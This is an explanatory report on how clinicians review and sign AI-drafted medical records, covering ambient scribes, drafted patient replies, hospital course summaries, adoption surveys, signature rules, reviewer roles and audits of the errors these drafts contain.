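# How clinicians review and sign AI-drafted medical records

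## What AI drafts in clinical care and what a signature means

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft many medical documents, and they rely on a clinician, usually a doctor or nurse, to check and approve each one. In a typical case, a patient sees a family doctor about a persistent cough. With the patient's consent, the doctor records their ten-minute conversation about the cough and a blood-pressure tablet the patient has stopped taking. Shortly after the patient leaves, an AI-drafted note appears on the screen under the usual headings. The doctor skims it, corrects the spelling of a drug, clicks to sign and calls the next patient.

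A *draft* is text that an AI system has produced for a clinical record or a patient and that no person has approved yet. *Sign-off* is when a person approves the draft, so that it enters the record or goes to the patient. The *reviewer* is whoever should check the draft before sign-off, often but not always the person who signs it. Most drafting, review and sign-off happens in the *electronic health record* (EHR), the software where a health system keeps patient records and clinicians sign them.

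### The drafts and their source material

Most AI-drafted clinical documents are visit notes, replies to patients' messages, or summaries of hospital stays. Large language models write all three. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) defines a large language model as a neural network trained on large quantities of text to predict the next word from the words before it. The software gives the model source material and an instruction, such as to write a clinic note under given headings, and the model generates plausible text piece by piece. This process does not guarantee that each sentence corresponds to something in the source.

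For visit notes, the tool is an *ambient scribe*, software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note from it. Speech-recognition software turns the recording into a transcript that marks who spoke, and the language model turns the transcript into a note. Some products also add information from the existing record. Either step can introduce mistakes. In one test that O'Kane and colleagues describe, speech recognition turned an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day into one to wear it for at least ten minutes. Writing the note also requires judgement about what to leave out, because a note is much shorter than a conversation. The software can also draft a referral letter or a letter to the patient from the same recording.

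Many health systems run a portal, a website or app through which patients can write to their clinic, and AI can draft the replies. The model receives the patient's message and selected parts of the record, such as the medication list or recent test results, and generates a reply that a clinician can edit, send or discard. The model cannot use relevant facts from parts of the record that the software did not supply.

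The *hospital course summary* is the part of a discharge summary that tells what happened during a hospital stay. The model condenses notes that many people wrote over days or weeks (the admission note, daily progress notes, specialists' opinions, operation reports) into a few paragraphs for the clinicians who take over the patient's care. The doctor who signs this summary may have met the patient late in the stay and can check much of it only by going back to the notes, whereas a doctor who signs a visit note can compare it with a conversation from minutes earlier.

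Two terms for errors recur in research on all these documents. A *hallucination*, which some researchers prefer to call a confabulation, is a statement in a draft that the conversation or record does not support. An *omission* is a relevant fact in the conversation or record that the draft leaves out. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays examples of both collected by Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog. One scribe wrote that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. Another left out a consultant's instruction that the patient should seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication. A single error can also be both, as when a scribe dropped the first word of the test result "null demyelination" and the patient read that they had nerve damage.

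*Automation bias* is a reader's tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. The doctor in the opening case would show it by signing a note that lists the blood-pressure tablet as current, a few minutes after hearing that the patient had stopped taking it. Some blood-pressure tablets cause a persistent cough, so the next doctor to open the record could misjudge the cause of a cough.

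### How common AI drafting is in 2026

The broadest US figures are hospital-level estimates from *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), which analysed 2,203 hospitals' responses to a national survey conducted from April to October 2025. An estimated 73% of hospitals used ambient documentation, 42% used AI to generate portal messages and 34% used it to generate discharge summaries for patients, which partly overlap with hospital course summaries. Overall, 77% used some form of generative AI, up from 32% in the previous year's survey. Among hospitals that used AI for portal messages, 77% relied solely on tools from their EHR vendor.

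Surveys of individual doctors give much lower numbers than these percentages, which do not show how many of a hospital's doctors use a tool or for how many of their notes. The American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body for US doctors, polled physicians in January and early February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Of the respondents, 28% used AI to document visit notes, charts or billing codes, up from 21% in 2024, and 19% used it to draft replies to portal messages, up from 9%. In a survey by Doximity, which runs an online network for doctors, 29% of US physicians used ambient scribes or similar voice tools in January 2026, up from 20% the previous April. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026), an AMA news article, gives a "use rate" of 81%, but that figure combines the 72% of physicians who used at least one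 AI application with another 9% who were unsure which ones their practice offered.

Figures for AI scribe use among British general practitioners (GPs) depend heavily on whom the researchers asked. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 598 GPs in September and October 2025. About 40% were using an AI scribe, on average in 60% of their consultations, and another 23% had tried one and stopped. Most current users had chosen their product on a colleague's recommendation. Three months later, *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession* (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,004 GPs through a website for doctors, and 212 of them (21%) used generative AI to document consultations in real time.

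The later figure is half the earlier one, so growth in use cannot explain the difference. Derksen and colleagues recruited through a market-research company, and their sample was younger and more male than the profession. Blease and colleagues asked about consultation notes only if GPs had already said they used generative AI, and some GPs who have a scribe may not think of it as generative AI. The two surveys support little more than a range of one fifth to two fifths of British GPs.

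In June 2025 NHS England, which runs the health service in England, told GPs to stop using AI scribes that did not meet its standards. By January 2026, according to Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* (2026), it was urging providers to adopt AI notetaking and had published a registry of 19 suppliers, each of which had certified its own compliance.

### What a signature asserts

When doctors signed notes they had written by hand, they identified themselves as the authors, vouched for the content and accepted responsibility for it. Nobody needed to separate these acts, because the same person knew the facts, wrote them down and signed the note.

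CGS Medicare, a contractor that handles claims for Medicare, the US federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, tells clinicians that the author must authenticate each service, including its documentation in the record, with a handwritten or electronic signature. The signature is therefore a claim of authorship. CGS Medicare also offers a sample attestation statement that covers accuracy and responsibility. In it, the clinician attests that the information is "true, accurate and complete to the best of my knowledge", and acknowledges that falsifying, omitting or concealing a material fact may bring administrative, civil or criminal liability. The form is optional, so one cannot assume that every signature on a note carries these assurances. The insurer Humana uses a looser definition, under which a handwritten signature signifies "knowledge, approval, acceptance or obligation",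 so a signature could mean only that someone approved the text, without knowing whether it was true.

Many people later act on the signed text. Other doctors prescribe from its medication list. Patients read their own records and sometimes find mistakes. In a survey for Healthwatch England, one in four adults had spotted an error in theirs, according to Pharmacy.biz's *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records*. The survey covered records in general, not AI drafts specifically. Insurers pay claims based on the note, and lawyers on both sides of a malpractice case cite it. Few of these readers were present when the care was given, and none can tell from the signature how carefully the signer read the note.

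### Signing other people's words before AI

Doctors were signing text they had not written long before language models existed. They dictated letters for typists and employed scribes to sit in on consultations and type the notes. Senior doctors also co-signed trainees' notes. These practices have rarely been measured. In their 2025 editorial *AI Scribes in Health Care*, Leung, Coristine and Benis repeat another researcher's complaint that nobody systematically collects data on how much medical scribes contribute to clinical errors.

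US billing rules handle such borrowed text through the signature. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, allows a physician to rely on a medical student's note of a visit instead of writing a new one. In its fact sheet for clinicians, *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements*, CMS says the physician must "review and verify (sign and date)" the student's entry. CMS thus treats a dated signature as evidence of the review.

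The agency revised the fact sheet in July 2025. LeadingAge, an association of providers of care for older people, reports that the new version requires a clinician's signature to authenticate any record transcribed by another party, and that "another party" now includes AI and dictation software. An AI draft is therefore treated like other transcribed text, which becomes the clinician's own when signed. The revision also rules out rubber-stamp signatures unless a disability prevents the signer from writing.

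The best-known measurement of how much review achieved under the older arrangements comes from speech recognition. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) studied 217 notes that 144 physicians had dictated in 2016 at two US health systems. Software converted each dictation to text, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the physician then reviewed and signed it. For comparison, students supervised by two physicians made a fresh transcript of every recording, replaying the audio at different speeds. The researchers marked each departure from that transcript in the software's output, the edited version and the signed note. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interprets the note and thereby affect the patient's care, either directly or through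 billing or litigation.

| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in total |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition output | 138 of 217 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 of 217 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 of 217 (7.8%) | 21 |

Most of the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% happened before the physician saw the text. The number of affected notes dropped by 121, and the transcriptionists' editing accounts for 106 of those. The physicians removed about half of the significant errors that reached them. O'Kane and colleagues cite the same two percentages in their discussion of clinician editing without mentioning the transcriptionists, so a reader could easily credit the whole improvement to the doctor who signs.

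Some of the errors they missed were easy to see. When transcriptionists cannot make out a word, they leave a blank with question marks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen signed notes (7.4%) still contained such marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Zhou and colleagues took this as a sign that some clinicians do not review their notes thoroughly, "if they do so at all". Other errors were harder to spot. One physician dictated an order for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed. The software left out "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician restored it.

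These results are part of the history of sign-off, but they can't be used to estimate how often clinicians catch errors in ambient scribes' drafts. The 2016 software transcribed dictation word for word, and some of its mistakes were absurd enough for a reader to notice, such as "cereal" for "serial" in the name of a procedure. A language model writes fluent sentences even when they are false. An ambient scribe's draft also usually goes straight from the model to the clinician, without a transcriptionist editing it first. Zhou and colleagues had warned that errors in dictated records might increase if clinicians took over all the editing from transcriptionists and could not review their notes adequately.

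## How a draft reaches the record and who reviews it

The transcriptionists in Zhou and colleagues' study corrected each note while listening to the doctor's voice. A person reviewing an AI draft may have a recording, a transcript or a long chart to check it against, or only their memory. This depends mostly on the kind of draft and whether the reviewer met the patient.

### Visit notes

An ambient scribe works from audio, so it misses anything nobody said aloud. If a doctor presses on a swollen ankle in silence, the doctor has to add the finding later. Speech recognition can also lose what was said. O'Kane and colleagues found that it often misheard or dropped short sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which can be a patient's whole answer to a question about chest pain. The doctor probably remembers the answer, but anyone who later checks the note against the transcript may not find it.

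O'Kane and colleagues describe a comparison of products in which a draft took about a minute for a 15-minute visit, fast enough for the doctor to read it before calling the next patient. With most of the products, the doctor had to copy and paste the text into the EHR. A doctor who does this reads the draft in the scribe's window, perhaps beside the transcript, but only the pasted text reaches the record.

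Where a scribe runs inside the EHR, the EHR company partly decides what the reviewer sees. Biro, Pines and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* that companies such as Epic and Oracle Health restrict what an outside product can display in their systems and how clinicians can interact with it. The same scribe can therefore look different to reviewers at two hospitals. Biro, Pines and colleagues include staff of Suki, which sells an ambient scribe and so has some interest in blaming EHR companies. But they also criticize scribe vendors, writing that few offer systematic evidence on how clinicians detect errors in a draft.

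The audio and transcript may be deleted after the doctor signs, though products differ in how long they keep them. According to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes*, NHS England wants organisations to delete both once a verified summary exists, unless they have a clear reason to keep them, such as monitoring the tool's performance. Deletion helps protect privacy, since a recording contains everything the patient said, including matters that don't belong in a medical record. But afterwards nobody can check the note against the conversation. If the patient disputes a sentence six months later, the only evidence is the note and what the doctor and patient remember. Even material that is kept may be hard for a later reader to obtain. A 2026 article in the trade magazine Physicians Practice warns that the vendor holds the audio, the interim transcript,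 the draft and the data about the visit.

### Replies to patients' messages

The reviewer of a drafted reply can read the patient's exact words. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the usual display, which shows the patient's message at the top and the draft below it, and lets the reviewer use the draft or write a reply from scratch.

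With both texts on the screen, the reviewer can quickly judge whether the draft answers the question, but can less easily tell which parts of the record the model received. In a pilot by English and colleagues, one of the 23 studies in the review, some replies became useful when the model also received the assessment and plan from the patient's last visit. A reply generated without the plan can read just as smoothly, so a reviewer who wants to be sure has to open the chart and look for anything that contradicts the draft.

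Once a reviewer sends a message to a patient, they can correct it only by sending another. A doctor can often correct a visit note before anyone else acts on it, but a patient may read a message within minutes and change a dose that evening.

### Summaries of hospital stays

The chart behind a hospital course summary remains available after sign-off, so the reviewer can in principle check every sentence against it. How long this takes depends on the kind of error. The doctor can confirm that the patient received a certain antibiotic by finding one entry, but would have to read the whole chart to confirm that the summary leaves out nothing important, and the draft is meant to save the doctor that work.

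A doctor who has looked after the patient all week can take some shortcuts when reviewing a draft, though one who has not may value the draft more. April Liang, a hospital physician quoted in Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries*, found drafts especially helpful for complex patients she met shortly before discharge. But a doctor can't check information against memory if they first learned it from the draft.

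### After sign-off

Later readers see the signed text but usually little of how it was produced. Software then uses that text as source material for the next draft.

Suppose the doctor in the opening case signs the note that wrongly lists the blood-pressure tablet as current. A month later the patient writes to the clinic, and the drafted reply advises them to keep taking their usual tablets. The patient then goes into hospital, where the admission note repeats the medication list and the hospital course summary lists the drug as continued. A conscientious doctor checks the summary against the chart and finds that three earlier documents agree with it, but all three are based on the same sentence from the first visit.

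The doctor in this example has confirmed that the summary matches the chart, but not that the chart is accurate. Copying and pasting between notes caused the same problem long before AI drafting. The problem could get worse as more notes begin as AI drafts, if reviewers miss errors in them.

### What each reviewer can check

A health system can assign several different people to check drafts. The table lists what each typically contributes, though their authority varies with local rules.

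| Reviewer | Knows first-hand | Must look up | Time and authority to reject a draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician who was in the room | The conversation, the examination and their own reasoning | Exact doses, old results, anything the software took from the record | Full authority, but often only minutes between patients |
| Attending physician signing for a resident | Their own contact with the patient, often brief | What the resident heard, found and did | Full authority, but many patients to cover |
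| Nurse or shared inbox team | The patient's message, sometimes the patient | The treatment plan and the reasons for it | Can discard a draft or pass the message on; may not be able to decide on treatment |
| Paid human scribe or quality reviewer | The recording, if they receive it | Anything nobody said aloud | Has paid time for the task; can correct text but must leave clinical questions to the clinician |
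| Coder | Billing rules, but nothing about the visit | Every clinical fact | Can query the clinician or hold a claim; normally cannot rewrite the note |
| Patient | Their own history and what happened in the room | Medical terms, test results | Can ask for a correction, usually after sign-off |

Being present at the visit matters largely because the clinician can then check a sentence against memory in a second or two. The clinician can also add remembered facts that the draft lacks. Memory becomes less reliable over an afternoon of similar visits, and it is little help with exact figures, such as a dose the patient read off a box. Having been at the visit also does not help with checking old information that the software added from the record.

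In US teaching hospitals, an attending physician (the senior doctor responsible for a patient's care) often signs notes by a resident (a doctor in training). The attending may have examined the patient but did not hear everything the resident heard. When residents wrote their own notes, a muddled history could alert the attending that the resident had misunderstood the case. AI drafting probably weakens this signal, because residents may submit equally fluent text whether or not they understood the case.

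Junior doctors may also end up checking notes of conversations they missed. Bracken, Whelehan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, studied an Irish hospital where first-year doctors (interns) write all the ward-round notes and discharge summaries. They ran simulated orthopaedic ward rounds with an ambient scribe and interviewed ten of the interns. One suggested that a single intern could check and print the AI notes, freeing the others for urgent jobs. Another said that the round is split between the orthopaedic ward and patients elsewhere in the hospital, and that someone who missed one part could log in to see what the team had decided.

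If the hospital adopted both ideas, some notes would go to an intern who had not been at the bedside. The intern could still correct "axial dressing", an error one participant noticed, to "Aquacel dressing", because anyone on the ward would know the product. A plausible but wrong dose or follow-up date would be much harder to spot. Bracken and colleagues collected these ideas after a simulation, so the ideas don't show how a real ward would divide the work. They do suggest that a busy team may see review as a task for whoever is free.

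A wider group of staff already reviews drafted messages. English and colleagues gave drafts to 93 physicians and advanced practice providers (such as nurse practitioners), 14 medical assistants and 12 nurses. Hu and colleagues reported that the nurses in this pilot were more likely than the other staff to recommend the tool. In a pilot by Garcia and colleagues, the reviewers included 14 nurses and eight clinical pharmacists. Afshar and colleagues reported that clinicians in a third pilot used 17.5% of the drafts overall, but 35.8% in a follow-up phase that added 17 nurses to the original 27 physicians.

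This is weak evidence that nurses review drafts differently from doctors, because there were few nurses and other things may have changed between the phases. If nurses do accept more drafts, this may be because they handle more of the routine questions, for which a generic reply is good enough. A more worrying possibility is that a nurse who did not make the treatment plan has fewer grounds for objecting to a sentence about it.

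Some services also pay a person to check the scribe's draft. This reviewer may be able to replay the audio, which the doctor rarely has time to do, but cannot know what the doctor felt during an examination or meant by an unfinished sentence. O'Kane and colleagues describe a study of one such hybrid service. Clinicians' work relative value units, a US measure of the amount of care they bill for, rose by 12.1%. Their after-hours documentation increased at first but had fallen by the end of the study. These results don't measure how many errors the human scribes caught, and because the service combined software with people, the gains can't be credited to either alone.

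Coders, who read the note to assign billing codes, can notice a contradiction or an unsupported diagnosis. But a fluent account of an examination that never took place will look to them like thorough documentation. The patient could immediately tell that the account was false, and patients do find errors in signed notes, but by then other people may have used the note.

### A US rule that names a qualified reviewer

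For translation, one US law specifies who must check a machine's text. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, a health law, prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Its regulations require these programmes to take reasonable steps to give patients with limited English meaningful access to care.

Machine translation comes up in 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3), which appears in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of three situations:

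- The underlying text is "critical to the rights, benefits, or meaningful access" of a person with limited English.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains "complex, non-literal or technical language".

A sheet of discharge instructions with drug names and doses would very likely meet at least one of these conditions.

The regulations also define who qualifies as a translator, in eCFR's *Definitions*. A qualified translator must have demonstrated proficiency in writing and understanding both languages. They must also be able to translate accurately and impartially, using any specialised vocabulary the text needs, and follow translators' ethical principles, including confidentiality. A separate definition covers bilingual staff who help patients in conversation, so a nurse who speaks Spanish with patients does not qualify to review a written translation on that basis alone.

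The provision is in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that concern gender identity. The government's notice of the decision (Federal Register, 2026) does not list 92.201 among the affected provisions, and the rest of the rule stands. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that it would keep enforcing the rule's protections against discrimination based on national origin, which in these regulations includes a group's linguistic characteristics.

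A clear strength of the rule as a model for reviewing AI drafts is that it requires reviewers to have demonstrated the relevant skill. However, its paragraph on machine translation does not set a minimum time or a method for the review, or require translators to record their changes.

The translator may also not know whether the English instructions are correct. If they wrongly tell a patient to continue a tablet, an accurate Spanish version will repeat the mistake. Someone who knows the patient's treatment has to check the English, and someone who knows both languages has to check the Spanish. A bilingual clinician who met the definition of a translator could do both, but many clinics will need two people.

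### Two published policies

Cleveland Clinic's *Less typing more talking* describes how the US hospital group introduced an ambient scribe for its outpatient clinicians in spring 2025. Physicians must review and approve AI-generated content before it enters the EHR, and patients must give verbal consent to the software. Clinicians could choose whether to use the scribe. Trainers ran live virtual sessions for groups of 50 three times a day, and within 15 weeks more than 4,000 of the 6,000 eligible physicians and advanced practice providers were using it. Clinicians are well placed to find errors because they check notes of their own visits, but with thousands of them reviewing, a manager would struggle to know how carefully each one looks.

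NHS England has written national guidance for several audiences, which each hospital or practice has to turn into its own procedures. *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* requires organisations to ensure that users review and approve any output before taking further action, to train staff, and to keep auditing the accuracy of the output. *Guidance for IG professionals*, for staff who handle information governance, links the check to data-protection law. It requires the scribe's user to always verify the output, so that they can correct any error before it affects the patient.

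NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* gives clinicians more practical advice. They can end a letter with a line stating that an ambient scribe helped to write it and that the professional responsible for its content has reviewed it. They should also consider whether information about other people belongs in the record. If a patient mentions her brother's drinking, the clinician may need to delete it even if the draft reports it correctly. Reviewing a draft therefore involves judging relevance and privacy, which someone who only compares the draft with the transcript could easily get wrong.

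NHS England says on a page for patients that people who use ambient scribes must check the notes before adding anything to the record and are responsible for doing so.

### The choices a health system makes

Cleveland Clinic and NHS England both have a clinician check every output before it enters the record. Health systems could also check a sample, check after release or use a second reviewer. They also have to decide what happens to a draft that nobody acts on.

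Auditing a sample of notes takes less work than reviewing them all, but it protects only the patients whose notes the auditor reads. Its main use is to estimate how often a tool or its users make errors. Small audits can also mislead. Suppose one note in 50 contains a serious error and the auditor recognises every such error. If the auditor reads 50 notes picked at random, the chance of finding no errors is about 36% (0.98^50). For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor needs to read about 150 notes.

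NHS England's guidance combines review of every draft with audits, which seems sensible, but its advice on deleting recordings complicates the audits. An auditor who has only the signed note can judge whether it is clear and consistent, but not whether it matches the conversation. To audit accuracy, an organisation has to use the exception for monitoring and keep some recordings, or at least transcripts, long enough to compare them with the notes. Keeping only transcripts would hide speech recognition errors.

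Checking after release makes the most sense when a mistake is easy to reverse. It is a poor choice for messages, because the patient may act on the reply before anyone checks it. For notes, a short delay between sign-off and wider release might give the clinician time for a second look, but a colleague who sees the patient that evening would have to work without the note.

A second reviewer helps to the extent that they catch errors the first one missed. If each catches half of the errors they read and their misses are unrelated, a quarter of the original errors remain. If they miss the same errors, half remain, the same as with one reviewer. Two doctors who read the same fluent draft beside the same chart could easily miss the same errors. A human scribe with the recording and a clinician who remembers the visit are a more promising pair, because the scribe can check the draft against what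 was said and the clinician can check it against what happened. The dictation services that Zhou and colleagues studied divided the work similarly.

The default determines what happens when the reviewer does nothing. In the portal display that Hu and colleagues illustrate, a blank reply is available beside the draft. In two early pilots, clinicians left most drafts unused. They used 12% of 21,323 drafts in the pilot by English and colleagues, and an average of 20% in the pilot by Garcia and colleagues, which generated 9,621 drafts. Clinicians may not have read some of the unused drafts, so these figures don't measure how often they reviewed a draft and rejected it. Still, the figures show that clinicians will often pass over a draft when the alternative is easy.

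Longer drafts are harder to replace. A clinician can replace a poor reply with a few sentences of their own, but one of the junior doctors whom Bracken and colleagues interviewed said that a complex discharge summary can take more than 30 minutes to write, and that three or four patients may go home in a day. A doctor with that workload may have full authority to reject a draft but not have time to write a replacement.

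## Errors that reviewers have to find

Researchers usually classify errors by whether the software left something out, added something or got something wrong. Classifying them by what the reviewer has to do to notice them is more useful for understanding sign-off, because reviewers can only correct the errors they notice. The examples in the table come from *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of three commercial ambient scribes.

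| Error | Example | How a reviewer can notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong word or number | A doctor prescribed Cetraben, a skin moisturiser, and the note listed cetirizine, an antihistamine | Compare each name and figure with what they remember or can look up |
| Invented fact | The recording did not capture the patient's answer about allergies, and the note listed an aspirin allergy | Ask of each statement whether anyone said it or did it |
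| Missing fact | A doctor told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note gave the advice but no diagnosis | Recall the visit independently and look for what is absent |
| Wrong speaker or person | A patient reported a temperature taken at home, and the note listed it as a measurement from the visit | Remember who supplied the information, or whom it concerned |
| Plan recorded as done | A patient still had to arrange a heart tracing (ECG), and the note recorded it as performed that day | Remember what they decided and how much of it has happened |

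Some errors are obvious. One note in the audit gave a patient's name as Gemzar, a chemotherapy brand, and another gave a body temperature of 13.7°C. Plausible errors are harder to spot. Stanciuc reports that Healthwatch England heard of a scribe that replaced a prescribed drug with another of a similar name. In the audit, a doctor told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave the dose as 500 mg up to four times a day. This halved the maximum dose, but it looks like an ordinary instruction, so a colleague would have no reason to question it.

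Drafts can also attribute a condition to the wrong person. One note attributed the maternal grandmother's cancer to the patient's mother. A reviewer who checks only that the family history mentions the cancer will miss this error.

Errors are especially hard to catch when the draft includes a plan that the clinician retracted. In one consultation the clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, and immediately took it back: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Two of the three products recorded the splint as treatment the patient had received. A reviewer who searched the transcript for "thumb spica" would find the phrase and might think the record was correct unless they read on. Fox and colleagues found this error in only one consultation, so we can't tell from it how often such errors occur.

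### Why omissions are the hardest to notice

A draft that leaves something out can still be accurate in every sentence. Suppose the draft in the opening case had not mentioned the blood-pressure tablet. The doctor could check each statement about the cough, find nothing wrong and sign a note that lacks the most useful clue to the cough's cause. Reading more slowly would not help much, because the doctor would need to recall the conversation separately and compare it with the draft. A draft with something under every heading does little to prompt that comparison.

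Omissions are also common. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, gave seven AI scribes the recordings of eight consultations between actors. Omissions, which included family history, smoking habits and details of medication, made up 83.8% of the errors the researchers found. Statements that contradicted the recording made up 8.3%, and hallucinations 7.8%.

Four doctors then rated each error's severity from 1 to 5, where 4 meant that it could delay a diagnosis or affect treatment and 5 that it could be fatal. Only 5.3% of omissions averaged 4 or more, compared with 18.8% of hallucinations and 17.6% of contradictions. But omissions were so common that they still made up 60% of the severe errors. A reviewer who checked every sentence in the draft but didn't look for missing information would therefore have missed most of the severe errors.

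The number of errors also varied by consultation. The median was five per note for a patient with a rash and zero for a patient with headaches. Draper and colleagues suggest this may be because the clinician gave a clear diagnosis and plan for the headaches, while the rash remained uncertain and needed further tests. If they are right, drafts are least reliable when the diagnosis is uncertain, which is when the next doctor most needs to know what the first one was considering.

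Omissions are also hard for automated checkers to detect. Fox and colleagues summarise a companion study that tested language models on notes with known faults, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance. The models scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at telling clean notes from notes with added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when the fault was a missing fact. People may not fail in the same way, but the result fits the idea that missing facts are harder to detect than false statements.

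Reviewers can also reasonably disagree about whether an omission is an error, because they may differ on which facts a note needs and where those facts belong. Fox and colleagues had a model re-examine 40 possible omissions that their audit had rejected, and it attributed ten of the rejections to the fact appearing elsewhere in the note. But a colleague who looks under "Allergies" will not find an allergy mentioned only in the middle of the patient's history.

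### An audit of 565 notes

Fox and colleagues tested three competing products on the same 142 consultations. Of these, 57 were recordings of British clinicians with actors as patients, and 45 were simulated US outpatient visits. The researchers wrote the other 40 themselves, and in 30 of those they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Two products generated notes from the audio. The third used transcripts and produced two notes per consultation, bringing the total to 565 notes.

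AI models did most of the counting. Claude Opus 5 read every note 12 times, looking for one specific kind of error on each of the first 11 passes and for any other errors on the last. It identified 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then checked each of these against the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject any they could justify rejecting. A third model settled disagreements. This left 618 verified findings in 177 notes, or 31.3% of all the notes (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Because several passes could find the same error, the 618 findings represent about 265 to 529 distinct errors, depending on the definition of a repeat.

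At least one error appeared in 21.3% of one product's notes, 40.4% of another's and 42.3% of the third's. These figures are a poor basis for ranking the products, since one worked from transcripts and the others from audio. The traps that the researchers planted in their own scenarios did not inflate the overall result, because notes from those scenarios had fewer failures than notes from the other recordings.

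The largest group, with 111 findings, concerned allergies and medication. Another 53 were diagnoses that the clinician had stated but the note left out. All 53 came from one product and appeared in both of its note formats, which looks like a fault in the vendor's note design. A doctor who used the product every day could learn to check for missing diagnoses.

Perhaps the strangest errors were physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. Two of the products recorded the patient's descriptions as if the clinician had observed them. In one call the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet the note had a physical-examination section describing the rash. The doctor who signs such a note can catch the error by remembering that the visit was a phone call. A later reader may not know that, and could compare the patient's rash with the description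 in the note, believing that a clinician had seen the rash during the visit.

Fox and colleagues counted 42 findings of this kind, from ten consultations. They could not calculate a rate because they had no reliable record of how many of the other consultations were also remote.

Of the 617 findings graded on a written severity scale, 476 ranked as critical, meaning they could plausibly change clinical action or safety. Earlier steps had already discarded most of the minor errors, so this three-quarters share does not apply to scribe errors as a whole.

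The audit's setting limits how far its 31.3% failure rate applies to a working clinic. It used no live patients, and real consultations are longer and messier. The products also had no patient record. When the audio did not establish a patient's name or sex, they often made one up, which accounts for 93 findings. They also turned phrases such as "yesterday" into calendar dates. An EHR would normally supply the patient's identity and the date of the visit. Without these two groups of errors, the share of notes with a failure falls to 24.8%, but that is only a rough guess at how a product connected to an EHR would perform. A record could prevent some errors and introduce others, for example from an out-of-date medication list.

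AI models counted the errors, and clinicians formally checked only 33 of the 618 findings. One of the researchers, a physician, upheld 20 of 21, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 of a separate sample. This suggests that few of the published findings are false. But nobody checked the 7,780 possible errors that the first model discarded as unimportant. The count also leaves out any error that this model never proposed. The researchers work at Composo, which builds AI evaluation tools, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, although the audit did not use or assess any Composo product.

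### How the instructions change the error rate

Fox and colleagues also tested how much their result depended on the standard of proof. They had Claude Opus 5 judge 115 of the notes again, with 1,295 possible errors, keeping the model, evidence and settings the same and changing only the instruction.

The model's original instruction was to reject a possible error if rejecting it was at all defensible. The new instruction was to judge as an informal reviewer would before sign-off, and to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if minor or arguable. The share of possible errors the model upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

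| Who judged, and how strictly | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third to settle disagreements, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same 115 notes could therefore support a claim that about a quarter of scribe notes contain an error, or that nearly all do. Even with the strict instruction, the choice of model doubled the share of notes with an error.

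The two instructions measure different things, so neither gives the true rate. For example, the strict panel upheld 4.3% of complaints about text under the wrong heading, while the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%. A doctor might well want to move such text before signing, but might also agree that leaving it where it was would do no harm.

Some evidence suggests that clinicians' own standard is closer to the lenient one. Fox and colleagues included 13 possible errors that the strict panel had rejected in the two clinicians' samples, without saying which they were, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine errors. However, the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw in total, so they may have tended to agree that anything on the list was an error.

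This makes published error rates very hard to compare. Omissions made up 23.1% of the verified findings in the audit, against 83.8% in the study by Draper and colleagues. The lower share may reflect how the audit verified findings rather than scribes becoming better at including everything. The strict panel upheld only 6.1% of possible omissions, compared with 24.6% of possible inventions, probably because a model can check whether a statement appears in the transcript more easily than it can judge whether a fact belonged in the note. Had the panel upheld both at the same rate, omissions would have been the largest class in the audit too.

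Human reviewers also have difficulty finding errors. Fox and colleagues cite a preprint by Bergman and colleagues, who work for a scribe vendor. In it, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working without assistance found errors in 6.2% of the same notes.

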